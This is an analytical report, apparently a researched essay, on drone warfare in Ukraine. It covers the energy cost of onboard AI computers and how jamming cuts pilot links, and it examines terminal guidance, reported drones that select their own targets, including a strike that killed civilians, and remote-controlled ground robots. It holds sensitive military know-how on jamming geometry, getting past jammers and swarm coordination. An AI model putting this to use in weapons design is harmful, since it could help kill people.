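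A large battery lets the team choose when to take that risk. The team could run the generator at full load for about two and a half hours, store the energy, and switch the generator off for the rest of the day. *Best Practices on Operationalizing Battlefield Energy* (McLachlan and Goodson, 2025) reports that US Army command posts did much the same in a 2024 exercise, cutting the running time of their 30 kW generators to six hours a day. Small teams in the same exercise ran their radios, drones and other electronics for 56 to 96 hours on a single storage module, without a generator. McLachlan and Goodson want the Army to send full batteries forward and bring empty ones back, as with water cans. Another American brigade has tried charging from its light vehicles, according to Defense One (2026).

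All of these arrangements need people to carry the batteries, fuel the generator, swap a battery after every flight and go out to find drones that come down before getting back. The team would also have to power and hide any docking station at the front.

### Why hovering is expensive

A drone stays up by pushing air down. Its lift depends on how much air it moves each second multiplied by the speed it gives that air, while the energy it uses rises with the square of that speed. For the same lift, moving a lot of air slowly therefore takes less energy than moving a little air fast. Small propellers reach only a little air, so they must move it fast and use more energy.

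For an ideal propeller, the power needed to hover is:

P = √(W³ / (2ρA))

where W is the drone's weight in newtons, ρ the density of the air and A the total area the propellers sweep. With four propellers about 24 cm across, the Mavic would need only 41 W. It actually uses about three times as much, because real propellers and motors waste energy and because the cameras, radio and flight electronics draw power too. Moving forward helps at first. The propellers meet more fresh air each second, so they don't have to push it as hard, and the Mavic uses less power at 32 km/h than standing still. At higher speeds drag eats up the saving.

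Hovering power increases with the square root of weight cubed, so 10% more weight takes about 15% more power. Everything on board counts toward that weight, including the battery, which makes up more than a third of the Mavic's total. *MEbots* (2025), a simulator that models a tiny drone's flight and electricity use together, includes the battery and the computer board in the mass it uses to calculate hovering power.

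### What a computer costs in flight time

If flying draws roughly 100 W, the 77 Wh battery lasts 46 minutes. Adding a computer that draws 15 W raises the total to 115 W and cuts the flight time to 40 minutes. This 13% loss is noticeable, but too small to rule out carrying the computer.

The drone also has to carry the computer. *VLA-AN* (2025), a project to run navigation software entirely on a small drone, added about 80 g for an NVIDIA Jetson Orin NX, a common robot computer. By the hover formula, a Mavic needs about 13 W to lift 80 g, nearly as much as the computer itself uses, and the flight time drops to 36 minutes. The formula may slightly overestimate the loss. *The Role of Compute in Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* uses a model in which a drone needs only about 30% more power when its total weight rises by 38%, and at that rate the Mavic would fly for about 38 minutes. Either way, carrying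 the computer shortens the flight by several minutes less than the raw numbers for a desktop machine might suggest, but by much more than the computer's wattage alone would.

NVIDIA's current modules draw more than 15 W at their higher settings. The table uses NVIDIA's power ranges for the Orin family and the newer Thor, and leaves out weight.

| Computer | Power setting | Flight time on 77 Wh |
|---|---|---|
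| None | 0 W | 46 min |
| Jetson Orin Nano | 7–25 W | 43–37 min |
| Jetson Orin NX | 10–40 W | 42–33 min |
| Jetson AGX Orin | 15–60 W | 40–29 min |
| Jetson Thor | 40–130 W | 33–20 min |

Some of these computers are too heavy for a small drone, even if its battery could power them. The Mavic's maximum take-off weight is 1,050 g, which leaves 135 g for extras. It could carry the 80 g installation, but not the one in *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation* (2026), where the same Orin NX and its carrier board weighed about 180 g. *VLA-AN* rejected the Thor as too heavy for small drones. On the drone that recorded *A 360-Degree Vision Dataset for Learning Yaw Control on GPS-Denied Micro-UAVs* (2026), the camera took up the entire payload, so the drone could not also carry a computer. To test the steering software, the researchers used a different small drone that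 sent video by Wi-Fi to a computer on the ground, which sent steering commands back.

### Memory, speed and heat

A neural network is a large set of numbers that a computer must hold in memory and calculate with to produce an answer. A language model with eight billion numbers, stored at half a byte each, takes up 4 GB. The computer normally reads all 4 GB to write each word or part of a word. The 8 GB Orin Nano can read about 102 GB a second, so it could write at most 25 of these pieces a second, and an answer of 100 pieces would take at least four seconds.

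The other programs on the drone need memory as well. *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning* found that the 8 GB Orin Nano could not hold its image-recognition software, language model and position-tracking software at the same time, so it used the 16 GB Orin NX at 25 W instead. A larger model therefore tends to need a board with more memory, which draws more power and shortens the flight.

Almost all the electricity that enters a processor becomes heat. The chip slows down if the heat can't escape, and a bigger heat sink to remove it adds weight. *Hardware- and Vision-in-the-Loop Validation of Deep Monocular Pose Estimation* (2026) tested a network that estimates a drone's position and orientation from a single camera. The network produced 5.5 estimates a second when it ran alone on the Orin NX computer, and 4.7 when it ran alongside the flight controller. Temperature also affected the rate.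 At 4.7 estimates a second, a drone flying at 10 metres a second travels about two metres between estimates, which is a long way during a landing.

Recognising objects is much easier. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) describes a detector designed to find small objects in aerial pictures. It processed 24 images a second on an Orin Nano and drew 11.4 W at its peak. The usual minimum for a drone flying below 30 km/h is 20 images a second. Faster detectors processed about 40 images a second on the same computer but were a few percentage points less accurate.

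A Mavic-sized drone can already find vehicles in its own video, though this shortens its flight by some minutes. Reasoning in words about what it sees is slower. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) timed language models running on a small onboard computer as they chose what a drone should do next, and they took about 4 to 17 seconds per decision. In one of the paper's scenarios, a drone low on battery would spend those 17 seconds following its old plan into strong wind.

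### What flight tests have measured

Few studies have directly tested how much onboard AI shortens a flight. The same UAVBench study recorded power readings but made no claim about flight time, because its researchers had not checked what the readings measured. Calculations like the one above take the place of the missing tests, but their results depend on their assumptions.

*Robust and Efficient Depth-based Obstacle Avoidance for Autonomous Miniaturized UAVs* (2022) reports a test in which a palm-sized drone hovered for 7 minutes 56 seconds without an added distance-sensing board and 7 minutes 22 seconds with it, a loss of about 7%. Carrying the board took more than twice as much power as running its sensors, and the avoidance software used almost no extra power. The test did not cover the added load of a computer for large neural networks.

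For a larger drone, *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm* (2025) estimates that adding 200 g of sensors, processor and batteries would cut a DJI Phantom 4's flight time from 30 minutes to 24. The paper's figure of a 20% increase in power use would actually give 25 minutes, but the estimate is in the right range.

Some papers claim that computing takes a much larger share of a drone's power. *EANS* (2025), which proposes an energy-saving navigation method, states that computing on very small drones takes about as much power as flying. That could be true of a small drone with an oversized computer, but *Improving Autonomous Nano-drones Performance via Automated End-to-End Optimization and Deployment of DNNs* measured the board running the navigation network at less than 2% of total power. *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for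 Monte Carlo tree search* (2026) states that running a common planning method on a 55 W processor would cut a drone's flight time tenfold. On the Mavic, it would cut flight time from 46 minutes to 30, not counting the effect of the processor's weight. A tenfold cut would require a drone that flies on about 6 W, which would be too small to lift the processor.

Faster computing can save energy by shortening a flight, as *MAVBench* (2019) also found in simulation. But a drone watching a trench doesn't save energy this way, because it has to stay there however fast its computer is.

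### Does limited power keep people in the loop?

One argument for keeping a human operator is that a small drone can't carry a powerful computer, so it has to use a small model, which makes more mistakes. The drone therefore sends its video to a person who can recognise things better. This argument is partly right. A larger model's extra accuracy does require more power and weight, and a drone whose camera takes up its whole payload can't interpret its own pictures at all.

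A drone that can't carry a computer needs a link, but the link can lead to a computer on the ground instead of a person, as it did in the 360-degree camera project. That computer can be as large as the generator can power, so the energy budget doesn't require a person to watch the screen.

Keeping a person connected also uses electricity. The radio on the drone uses fairly little. DJI limits its radiated power to under 33 dBm, about 2 W, though it gives no figure for how much electricity the transmitter draws. On the ground, a Starlink Mini left on all day takes 600 to 960 Wh and a standard terminal takes at least 1,800, compared with 90 Wh to run a 15 W computer for six hours of flying. The team may want the terminal anyway, to send video to headquarters or receive orders, so removing the operator would not save all of that. Only power drawn on the drone shortens its flight. On a larger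 machine that carries its own terminal, the choice between a satellite link and onboard computing is more direct, because the Mini's 25 to 40 W is about what an Orin NX computer draws at its higher settings. A Mavic can't carry the Mini, which weighs more than the whole drone.

Better chips weaken the argument further. NVIDIA claims Thor does 3.5 times as much computing per watt as the AGX Orin. So far NVIDIA has used the gain to build a more powerful computer whose lowest power setting is 40 W, which doesn't help a small quadcopter. Specialised chips may help small drones sooner. *Multi-primitive in-memory computing for Monte Carlo tree search* proposes an in-memory design that would run its planning method on about 0.06 W, although planning is only one of the drone's jobs.

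People who work with these machines at the front don't put energy first either. When Vladyslav Urubkov of the Come Back Alive foundation discussed ground robots in the Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* (2026), the biggest constraint to emerge was connectivity. Power supply ranked lower, among the things donors should provide with the robots. Ground robots don't have to hover, so his ranking might not hold for quadcopters.

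The need for electricity explains why soldiers have to stay near their drones much better than why they approve what the drones do. A drone that picked its own targets would still need someone to change its battery every half hour, but that person would have no part in the decision to attack and could do the job without seeing the video.

Having a person approve an attack doesn't save electricity. Once the software has marked a vehicle on the screen, the drone has already spent the energy to find it, and letting the software order the attack would take almost no further computing. Hovering for a minute while an operator decides uses about 2 Wh, which is one thirty-eighth of the battery and eight times what a 15 W computer uses in that minute. If energy were the only concern, a team would stop asking for approval. A team that keeps asking may not trust the software to tell its own vehicles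 from the enemy's, or its commanders or its country's laws may require a person to answer for the attack, however large the battery is.

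## Attack drones in Ukraine: what happens when jamming cuts the operator's link

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies using video from its onboard camera, often straight into a target. It usually depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. If jamming cuts either link, the pilot can't steer properly. Engineers on both sides of the war in Ukraine have responded by protecting the links and by writing software that can finish an attack without them.

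### How a drone loses contact with its pilot

At twice the distance from a transmitter, a receiver picks up only a quarter of the power, and the ground can block the signal altogether. Over perfectly smooth ground, the greatest distance at which a drone still has a clear path to the pilot's antenna is roughly:

d = 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the antenna and the drone in metres. An antenna on a 4-metre mast can reach a drone 49 km away if the drone is flying at 100 metres, but only 12 km away once it has come down to one metre. Hills, buildings and trees cut these distances much further. A pilot can therefore lose the picture in the final dive with no jammer anywhere near.

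Jamming works best close to the target, because that is where the drone is near the jammer and far from its pilot. If the two transmitters have equal power and similar antennas, and nothing blocks either signal, the drone receives them in this ratio:

jammer / pilot = (distance to pilot / distance to jammer)²

If a drone is 5 km from its pilot and 250 metres from a jammer of the same transmitting power, the jamming reaches it 400 times stronger than the pilot's commands. Kateryna Bondar's study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres. Larger jammers with their own generators cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also interfere with Ukrainian drones.

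A small jammer beside a tank mainly blocks the pilot's commands, because the command receiver is on the drone. The video receiver is kilometres away with the pilot, who may still see the video after losing control, even as the drone misses. Changing frequency helps against jamming, but some radios can't do it. According to CSIS, the X2, an older drone from the American company Skydio, used fixed frequencies and did badly against Russian jamming in 2022.

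Delay is also a problem when the target moves. CSIS mentions delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 64 km/h covers 36 to 53 metres. Direct analogue video links are normally much faster, so the figure may apply to signals that pass through relays or a lot of processing.

### Relays, cables and terminal guidance

A relay is a second transmitter, often on another drone, that passes the signals on. It can hover high enough to send signals over a hill, and it can be closer to the attacking drone than the pilot is. If the relay is 1 km from the drone, the jammer in the example above has an advantage of 16 to 1 instead of 400 to 1. The pilot still makes every decision, but the team has two aircraft to power and keep in the air, and CSIS notes that relays are not always available or reliable. *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025) reports growing use of "motherships", uncrewed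 aircraft that carry FPV drones part of the way.

Fibre-optic drones replace the radio link with a thin glass fibre that unreels behind the drone, carrying video to the pilot and commands to the drone. Radio jamming has no effect on this link, and neither end gives off a radio signal for the enemy to find. The pilot can change targets or break off the attack until the moment of impact. But the drone has to carry the spool and can't fly farther than the fibre reaches, and the pilot loses control if the fibre snags and breaks.

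Terminal guidance instead lets a drone continue its attack after the link fails. CSIS describes one such system, VGI-9, which drone makers called one of the most widely used. The pilot enters a PIN before the mission, then flies towards the target area while watching an on-screen reading of signal quality. If jamming starts on the way, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. The pilot then finds a target, confirms it by eye and locks on. The software steers from then on, but the pilot can still adjust the drone's aim towards a weaker part of the armour while the link lasts.

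Suppose the drone locks on from a kilometre away and flies at 20 metres a second towards a tank whose jammer reaches 300 metres. The approach takes 50 seconds. For the first 35, the pilot is on the loop, provided the system accepts a command to break off. For the last 15, the jammer cuts the link and nobody can call off the attack, even if the tank's crew climbs out to surrender.

| Response | What the operator decides | Last chance to call off the attack |
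|---|---|---|
| Relay | Everything | Impact, if the link holds |
| Fibre-optic cable | Everything | Impact, if the fibre holds |
| Terminal guidance | Route, target and moment of lock-on | When the link fails |
| Software that selects the target | Area and types of target | Launch |

Jamming alone doesn't require anyone to let software choose the target. A pilot who can see the target before the link fails can choose it, and a planner can choose a bridge or a fuel depot from photographs the day before. Software has to choose only when nobody can see the target in time, as with a truck that might be anywhere on a long road behind the enemy's jammers, and even then an army could decide not to attack it.

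On an FPV drone, software flies the end of the flight because the jammers are around the target. Ukraine's long-range drones meet much of their jamming earlier, in a strip about 60 km wide that they have to cross to reach Russia, so software handles the middle of the flight. It finds the way by comparing the camera's view with stored satellite and terrain images. CSIS reports that on the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine sends against oil refineries, operators mostly fly the final approach by hand, in one case against a target more than 1,250 km away. Ukrainian officials would not say how the operators keep contact with the drone.

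### How good is the evidence for terminal guidance?

CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and that a team often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. These figures come from dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several interviewees from different units and companies agreed on the success rates.

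If each drone has the same chance p of hitting, a team needs 1/p drones on average to score a hit, which is about eight drones at 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. The number of drones per target therefore follows from the hit rate and doesn't confirm it independently. The summary's statement that guided strikes are "three to four times more likely to succeed" is also hard to reconcile with the ranges, which give ratios from 3.5 to eight.

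The improvement depends heavily on the pilot. Frontline operators told CSIS that cheap FPV missions usually succeed 10 to 15 percent of the time, but that very skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time. Guidance would roughly double the hit rate of those skilled pilots and help beginners much more, which matters to an army that has to keep training new pilots.

Interviews can't isolate the effect of the guidance software from other changes that came with it. A controlled trial would have the same crews fly the same drones with guidance switched on or off at random, and would count every launch. The first units to get the kits may have had better pilots. Fitting a kit can mean replacing an analogue camera with a digital one, which might help by itself. Pilots may have saved guided drones for big, easy targets. The manufacturers were also selling the product, and even honest soldiers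 remember hits better than drones lost on the way.

The definition of success is also unclear. The interviewees expected guided drones to land within a "reasonable radius", and VGI-9 can hit a tank but miss the spot where a hit would destroy it.

The biggest difficulty with the 75 percent hit rate is that it is unclear which drones interviewees counted. Terminal guidance can't help a drone that crashes or loses its way before it locks on to a target. For 75 percent of launched drones to hit, at least 75 percent must get close enough to lock on, and most of the failures of ordinary drones would have to happen after that point. This is possible where most jammers are next to the drones' targets, and cruise control may save some drones earlier in the flight. But if interviewees counted only the drones that locked on, the hit rate for all launched drones would be lower.

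The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100. If hit rates really rise from 15 to 75 percent, a $100 module pays for itself on any drone costing more than about $25. Yet in 2024 Ukraine began buying only 10,000 drones with AI features, out of nearly two million. Slow procurement explains some of this, as does the several weeks to a month it takes to fit ZIR, another guidance kit, to a new type of drone. But an army this short of people would probably have moved faster if the benefit were that large everywhere.

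Terminal guidance very probably helps, because a drone that has locked on to its target doesn't need the signal that the jammer blocks. How much it typically helps an average crew is much less certain.

### Decoys, weather and mistaken targets

Reports of failures are mostly anecdotes that don't include the number of launches. CSIS mentions sensors that malfunction in harsh weather and software that struggles to follow fast or camouflaged targets. It also says recognition software can spot decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but engineers must keep retraining it as the enemy changes its methods. A model may therefore do well against the decoys in its training images but badly against newer ones.

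According to MTV Uutiset's *Myllerrys Ukrainan johdossa kiihtyy*, a Finnish report on the Ukrainian leadership, critics within the army complain that drones work poorly in fog and wind. This supports buying artillery shells, which those critics wanted, more than it supports keeping pilots, because fog blocks the camera whether a person or a program is flying the drone.

A person's judgement could matter most in avoiding misidentification. ZIR can recognise infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars and minivans, but recognising a minivan does not establish who is inside. With terminal guidance, the pilot is responsible for checking this before locking on, though a blurred analogue picture may not show it. If the software selects the target, no person checks again after launch.

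### Reports of drones that choose their own targets

According to CSIS, whose account runs to the end of 2024, autonomy in this fuller sense was "not yet present on the battlefield". Software did separate jobs, such as recognising objects or steering, and people decided whether to attack. Bondar told GZERO Media (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*) that her military contacts considered themselves very far from "real killer robots".

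In her next study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) reaches a different conclusion about Russia, judging that it has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat, a small attack drone called the V2U. Ukrainian analysts who took apart intercepted V2Us found no parts that would let an operator control them, but found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software. The drones also flew through jamming, appeared to choose targets independently, and coordinated with one another by sight.

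V2U drones can coordinate without radio by watching one another's wings, which are a different colour on each drone, according to The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*. A red one might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over the first target. However, a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may attack out of turn and lead the others after it.

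Accounts of the V2U's hardware differ. International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* cites Ukrainian military intelligence for a parts list that includes an Intel wireless adapter. Such adapters normally work over short distances, so technicians could have used it to load a mission before launch, but it would be poorly suited to steering a drone many kilometres away. Different batches may also have contained different parts.

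Ukraine may have tried something similar earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a *New Scientist* report in which a Ukrainian drone maker said ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy anything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed. The maker, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), said there was no connection to the drones and no video. The drones therefore could not have reported the two deaths. Somebody must have learned of them another way, perhaps from a reconnaissance drone, whose footage could help verify the claim.

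If the story is true, CSIS was wrong to say that no such weapon had appeared on the battlefield. Its broader account would still hold, because ten drones in a single test are a tiny fraction of the number Ukraine flew that year.

The reported strikes in Crimea are more recent. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of *New York Times* reporting, former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov described continuing tests there of systems that select targets independently. Nobody had reported deaths from these attacks by late August 2026. Fedorov was well placed to know, but he was also the programme's leading advocate, and his statement includes no evidence that outsiders can check.

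### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

There is more physical evidence about a Russian attack on 6 July 2026. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that a small Molniya drone, which looks like a model aeroplane, came down towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. It hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

Ukrainian investigators and drone experts concluded that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Its software then chose the exact target there, probably propane tanks. Nobody could intervene after launch, but people had already decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and they remain responsible for that decision. Local officials told Kramer that Russia had been attacking fuel pumps, gas tanks and military recruitment offices with these drones.

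*AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi*, a Slovenian news report, cites the Austrian colonel Markus Reisner, who points out that a pilot can hesitate or reconsider at the last moment, even from far away. A pilot under orders to hit a petrol station might well have carried on. The software would have stopped only if its makers had trained it to do so when it detected people, and there is no sign that they had. The same report describes residents covering their gas tanks with sloping plastic sheets so that drones won't recognise the shape, but gives no evidence that this works.

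Kramer quotes Bondar as calling this the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Three months earlier, Bondar's study had mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if they were less well documented.

### What recovered hardware can prove

Meduza reports that the Molniya drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the fatal one flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The computer from the petrol station attack was unencrypted, so they could read the terrain images and code stored on it.

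A missing antenna is good evidence that no pilot was steering the drone by radio, unless the antenna broke off in the crash. A fibre-optic drone wouldn't need one either, but it would normally leave a spool. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without an antenna might also be following a preset route. Weapons that fly to stored coordinates have no operator after launch and don't choose anything.

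If the drone can't send its camera's pictures home, only software on board can use them in flight. But that software may be using them just to recognise landmarks and stay on course, which is what the stored terrain images were for. The Nvidia computer doesn't establish whether the drone chooses its own targets either. An analyst quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reportedly Shoots Down Russia’s New AI-Powered Shahed-136 Drone* describes the same module, including the one in the V2U, as equipment for terminal guidance, and a pilot or planner may have picked the target beforehand.

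The code is much stronger evidence. Ukrainian experts said it showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack, including propane tanks. But to establish what the software did on 6 July, investigators would also need a record of that flight, such as a log of the objects it detected and the one it steered towards.

Outsiders still depend heavily on the Ukrainian officials. *New York Times* reporters photographed the modules in two other drones that had not exploded, and Nvidia confirmed that the pictures showed its product. That confirms the make of the computer but not what was in its memory. Meduza points out that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Ukraine also has an interest in publicising both Russian attacks on civilians and the American chips in Russian weapons. Even so, the evidence is consistent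 and strongly supports the claim that Russia is testing drones that pick their own targets, though it is somewhat weaker on what this drone did in its last seconds.

### One pilot, several drones

Jamming is one reason to give drones more autonomy, and Ukraine's shortage of soldiers is another. The Straits Times reports that even the smallest drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, unless it flies a preset path. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, has put a whole raid under a single operator to save manpower.

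Systems that let one person run several drones differ in which decisions they leave to that person. With Pasika, made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering, the drones fly to an area by themselves and circle there until the operator identifies targets and tells them to strike. Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, has used one operator with a scout drone and two bombers. The operator uses the scout to find and choose the target, and the bombers then attack it automatically.

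The fan-out formula overestimates how many machines one operator can handle when several need help at once, and a jammer can cut off all five bombers together. If all five reach their targets at the same time, the pilot has a fifth of the time to check each one. The raid also still needs people on the ground to load the bombs and change the batteries.

The pilot also has more to learn. In LB.ua's *Що змінилося для пілотів БпЛА за чотири роки війни* (2026), a trainer from Lasar's Group recalls that in 2022 and 2023 the unit had one aircraft model with one communications system. Now it has four or five models with different systems, and a pilot who has flown one model from one place for two years may know very little about another. CSIS, by contrast, reports that soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in half an hour to a day. Both are plausible, because pressing the lock-on switch is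 easy to learn, but learning what to do when the signal behaves strangely takes much longer, as it did for the Patriot crews.

### The danger to drone crews

Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets. Russia's Rubicon, a specialised drone organisation, hunts Ukrainian drone crews and can find them more easily when they transmit by radio. A drone that needs no pilot lets its crew launch it and leave. A fibre-optic cable also removes the radio signal, but the pilot still has to steer the drone from the other end of the cable until it hits something.

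The risk that a pilot's transmissions will draw an attack is a good reason to automate the flight, but a weaker reason to automate the choice of target. Terminal guidance already shortens how long a pilot must transmit. A crew can also run a cable from its antenna to a shelter some distance away, so that an attack on the antenna doesn't kill the pilot. Even a drone that chooses its own targets needs a crew to launch it near the front, where Russian drones can also find the crew.

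### Ukraine's policy on who decides

Ukrainian officials told CSIS that they accept software taking over any job where it helps, as long as people still decide whether to attack. CSIS calls this "human in the loop", but describes it partly as the operator's ability to override the machine, which would only be "human on the loop".

Ukrainian law did not define autonomy or autonomous weapons when CSIS wrote. The government planned to follow international law, which also has gaps on the subject. Keeping the decision with a human therefore depended largely on military practice, which commanders can change more easily than a statute.

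Fedorov told Resilience Media that his ministry aimed to put machine vision and AI on "100%" of frontline drones, and his talk included a film with the promise of a front line held by robots instead of people. A pilot could still choose every target if all drones had machine vision, but in the Crimea tests, as Fedorov described them, the software chooses.

President Zelenskyy dismissed Fedorov in July 2026 after six months as defence minister. MTV Uutiset reports that in a dispute over what to buy, Zelenskyy had sided with the army's commander, who wanted more artillery shells. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Fedorov predicted that Ukraine would keep relying on drones and robots after his departure.

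## Ground robots in Ukraine: many missions, little autonomy

Ukraine also uses ground robots, mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles that carry supplies forward and wounded soldiers back. They completed 25,143 missions in August 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The year's total had passed 100,000 by 20 August. In the missions that Ukrainian units have described in detail, a person usually drives the robot by remote control.

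Ground robots in Ukraine have little autonomy partly because software is still bad at crossing broken ground. Another reason is that remote control already gives the army most of the safety it wants, since a driver several kilometres away is much safer than a soldier on the road.

Some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. In January, ArmyInform's *Evacuation of three wounded using a UGV* (2026) mentioned that Delta, the Ukrainian forces' battlefield software, had gained a tool for planning and reporting robot missions. If the ministry uses that tool to count missions, the total would rise as more units started reporting. The fleet has also grown. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine and bomb-disposal technician writing for the Modern War Institute, reports that Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 ground robots in 2025, up from 2,000 in 2024. There were fewer than two missions in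 August for each robot delivered in 2025, so many of those robots must be lost, broken or idle.

The robots do very little fighting. In *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, Bidochko (2026) reports that about 95% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's robot tasks are supply or evacuation, and only 2% are combat. The brigade says its robots delivered 300 tons a month by early 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. If each robot carries 450 pounds (about 200 kg), the load Rivero gives, that would take roughly 1,400 trips a month, or nearly a fifth of the missions the ministry counted in January. That share is plausible for a brigade with its own robot battalion, but the brigade may also have larger robots, or other units may not have reported all their trips.

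### Why driving is harder to automate than flying

A quadcopter at 50 metres flies through nearly empty air, so it can fly straight from one point to the next if its software knows its position and height. A ground robot's software has to assess every metre of ground. A puddle a few centimetres deep can look the same to a camera as a flooded shell crater. Tall grass can look as solid as a wall, though a robot can push through it, and it can also hide a tree stump. A robot that avoids everything doubtful hardly gets anywhere, but one that treats grass as passable will sooner or later hit a stump.

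People also find this hard when they have only a video feed. In Afghanistan in 2013, Rivero spent nearly forty minutes driving a bomb-disposal robot down a shallow ravine. The robot had four cameras, but none showed clearly what the tracks were about to hit. Every few metres he stopped, switched between the cameras and tried to work out the shape of the ground. A drone overhead helps a great deal because it shows the robot and the ground around it.

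A ground robot's antenna is also close to the ground, where terrain and buildings block radio signals most. An attack drone flies that low only in its last seconds, but a ground robot stays there for the whole journey. Rivero's team regularly lost contact with its robot. Missions failed most often because the robot lost line of sight around buildings and ditches, and someone then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand.

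Delay matters less for ground robots than for drones, because most ground robots are slow. At 18 km/h, a robot travels 1.25 metres during a quarter-second delay, which is enough to put a wheel in a ditch. The driver can slow down to reduce that risk, but a pilot steering a drone into a moving truck can't.

A ground robot can easily stop and wait for help using almost no power, whereas a quadcopter has to keep its rotors turning to hover. Waiting would be an excellent fallback if there were no enemy, but near the front a robot stopped on a road is an easy target for any attack drone that finds it.

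### The people behind one robot

A single supply run can involve a driver, an observation drone's crew, soldiers who load and unload the cargo, and mechanics. Rivero reports that Ukrainian brigades keep workshops of ten to twelve people in their drone battalions, and that mud, rough terrain and mine blasts make ground robots harder to maintain than aerial drones. Evacuations can need even more people. A soldier quoted by Small Wars Journal (2025) wanted artillery, drones and diversions to protect a robot carrying the wounded.

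The driver connects to the robot through a Starlink satellite terminal, a direct radio, a fibre-optic cable or a relay on an aerial drone. Several relays can form a mesh, a network in which each radio passes on signals for the others, so the link can survive the loss of one. Jammers on both sides disrupt radio control, as they do with aerial drones. Rivero also blames poor video on Starlink connections that sometimes carry as little as 10 megabits a second. That should be enough for several modest video streams, so short dropouts or a slower upload from the robot are more likely causes.

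A driver who steers all the time can't neglect the robot, so its neglect time is about zero and the fan-out formula gives one robot per driver. Even so, the robots need few drivers relative to Ukraine's army, which has hundreds of thousands of people. If each of August's roughly 811 missions a day had taken three hours and 25 minutes, as one long evacuation did, the driving would have filled about 350 eight-hour shifts a day. Saving a few hundred drivers is therefore a weak reason to automate. Automation would be much more valuable if it kept a robot going when its link failed.

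### The Bizon evacuation, step by step

In March 2026 the 25th Airborne Brigade described rescuing a soldier near Pokrovsk, in eastern Ukraine, with a robot called Bizon. Levytska (2026) quotes the crew at length in *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated*, and ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk using a robotic ground system* (2026) is a shorter report. Both are based on the brigade's account, so neither independently confirms the other.

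The soldier had lost a foot to a mine, and his comrades had given him first aid and taken him to a dugout. The brigade's commander, who goes by Burzhui, then had to decide how to get him out. Mines and enemy fire ruled out an ordinary vehicle, so he could only be carried out on foot or by a robot. The commander was weighing the wounded man's chances against the lives of the people who would carry him. Software could have compared the routes and the likely losses on each, but an army would probably want an officer to answer for that decision however good its software was.

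The robot travelled 12 km to reach him, partly along a field road at night. Software that follows map coordinates could probably have driven some of this, provided that satellite navigation worked and nothing new blocked the road. Human operators sometimes have little more than coordinates to go on themselves. ArmyInform reports that in another rescue, rain and fog forced the operator to guide the robot "blindly by coordinates". Even with such software, people who knew the ground would still have had to choose a passable route.

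Soldiers lifted the man into the robot's capsule. No driving software could have done this.

About halfway along the route, the crew was told to hide the robot because there were many drones in the sky. Nets along the road made it hard to turn into the forest, so the crew pulled over and stopped. A Russian FPV drone then hit the robot. Software following a simple rule such as "stop when drones are near" could also have stopped the robot, but the result would have been the same. Finding cover is much harder, because the software would have to recognise that the nets obstructed the turn and judge how visible the robot was from above.

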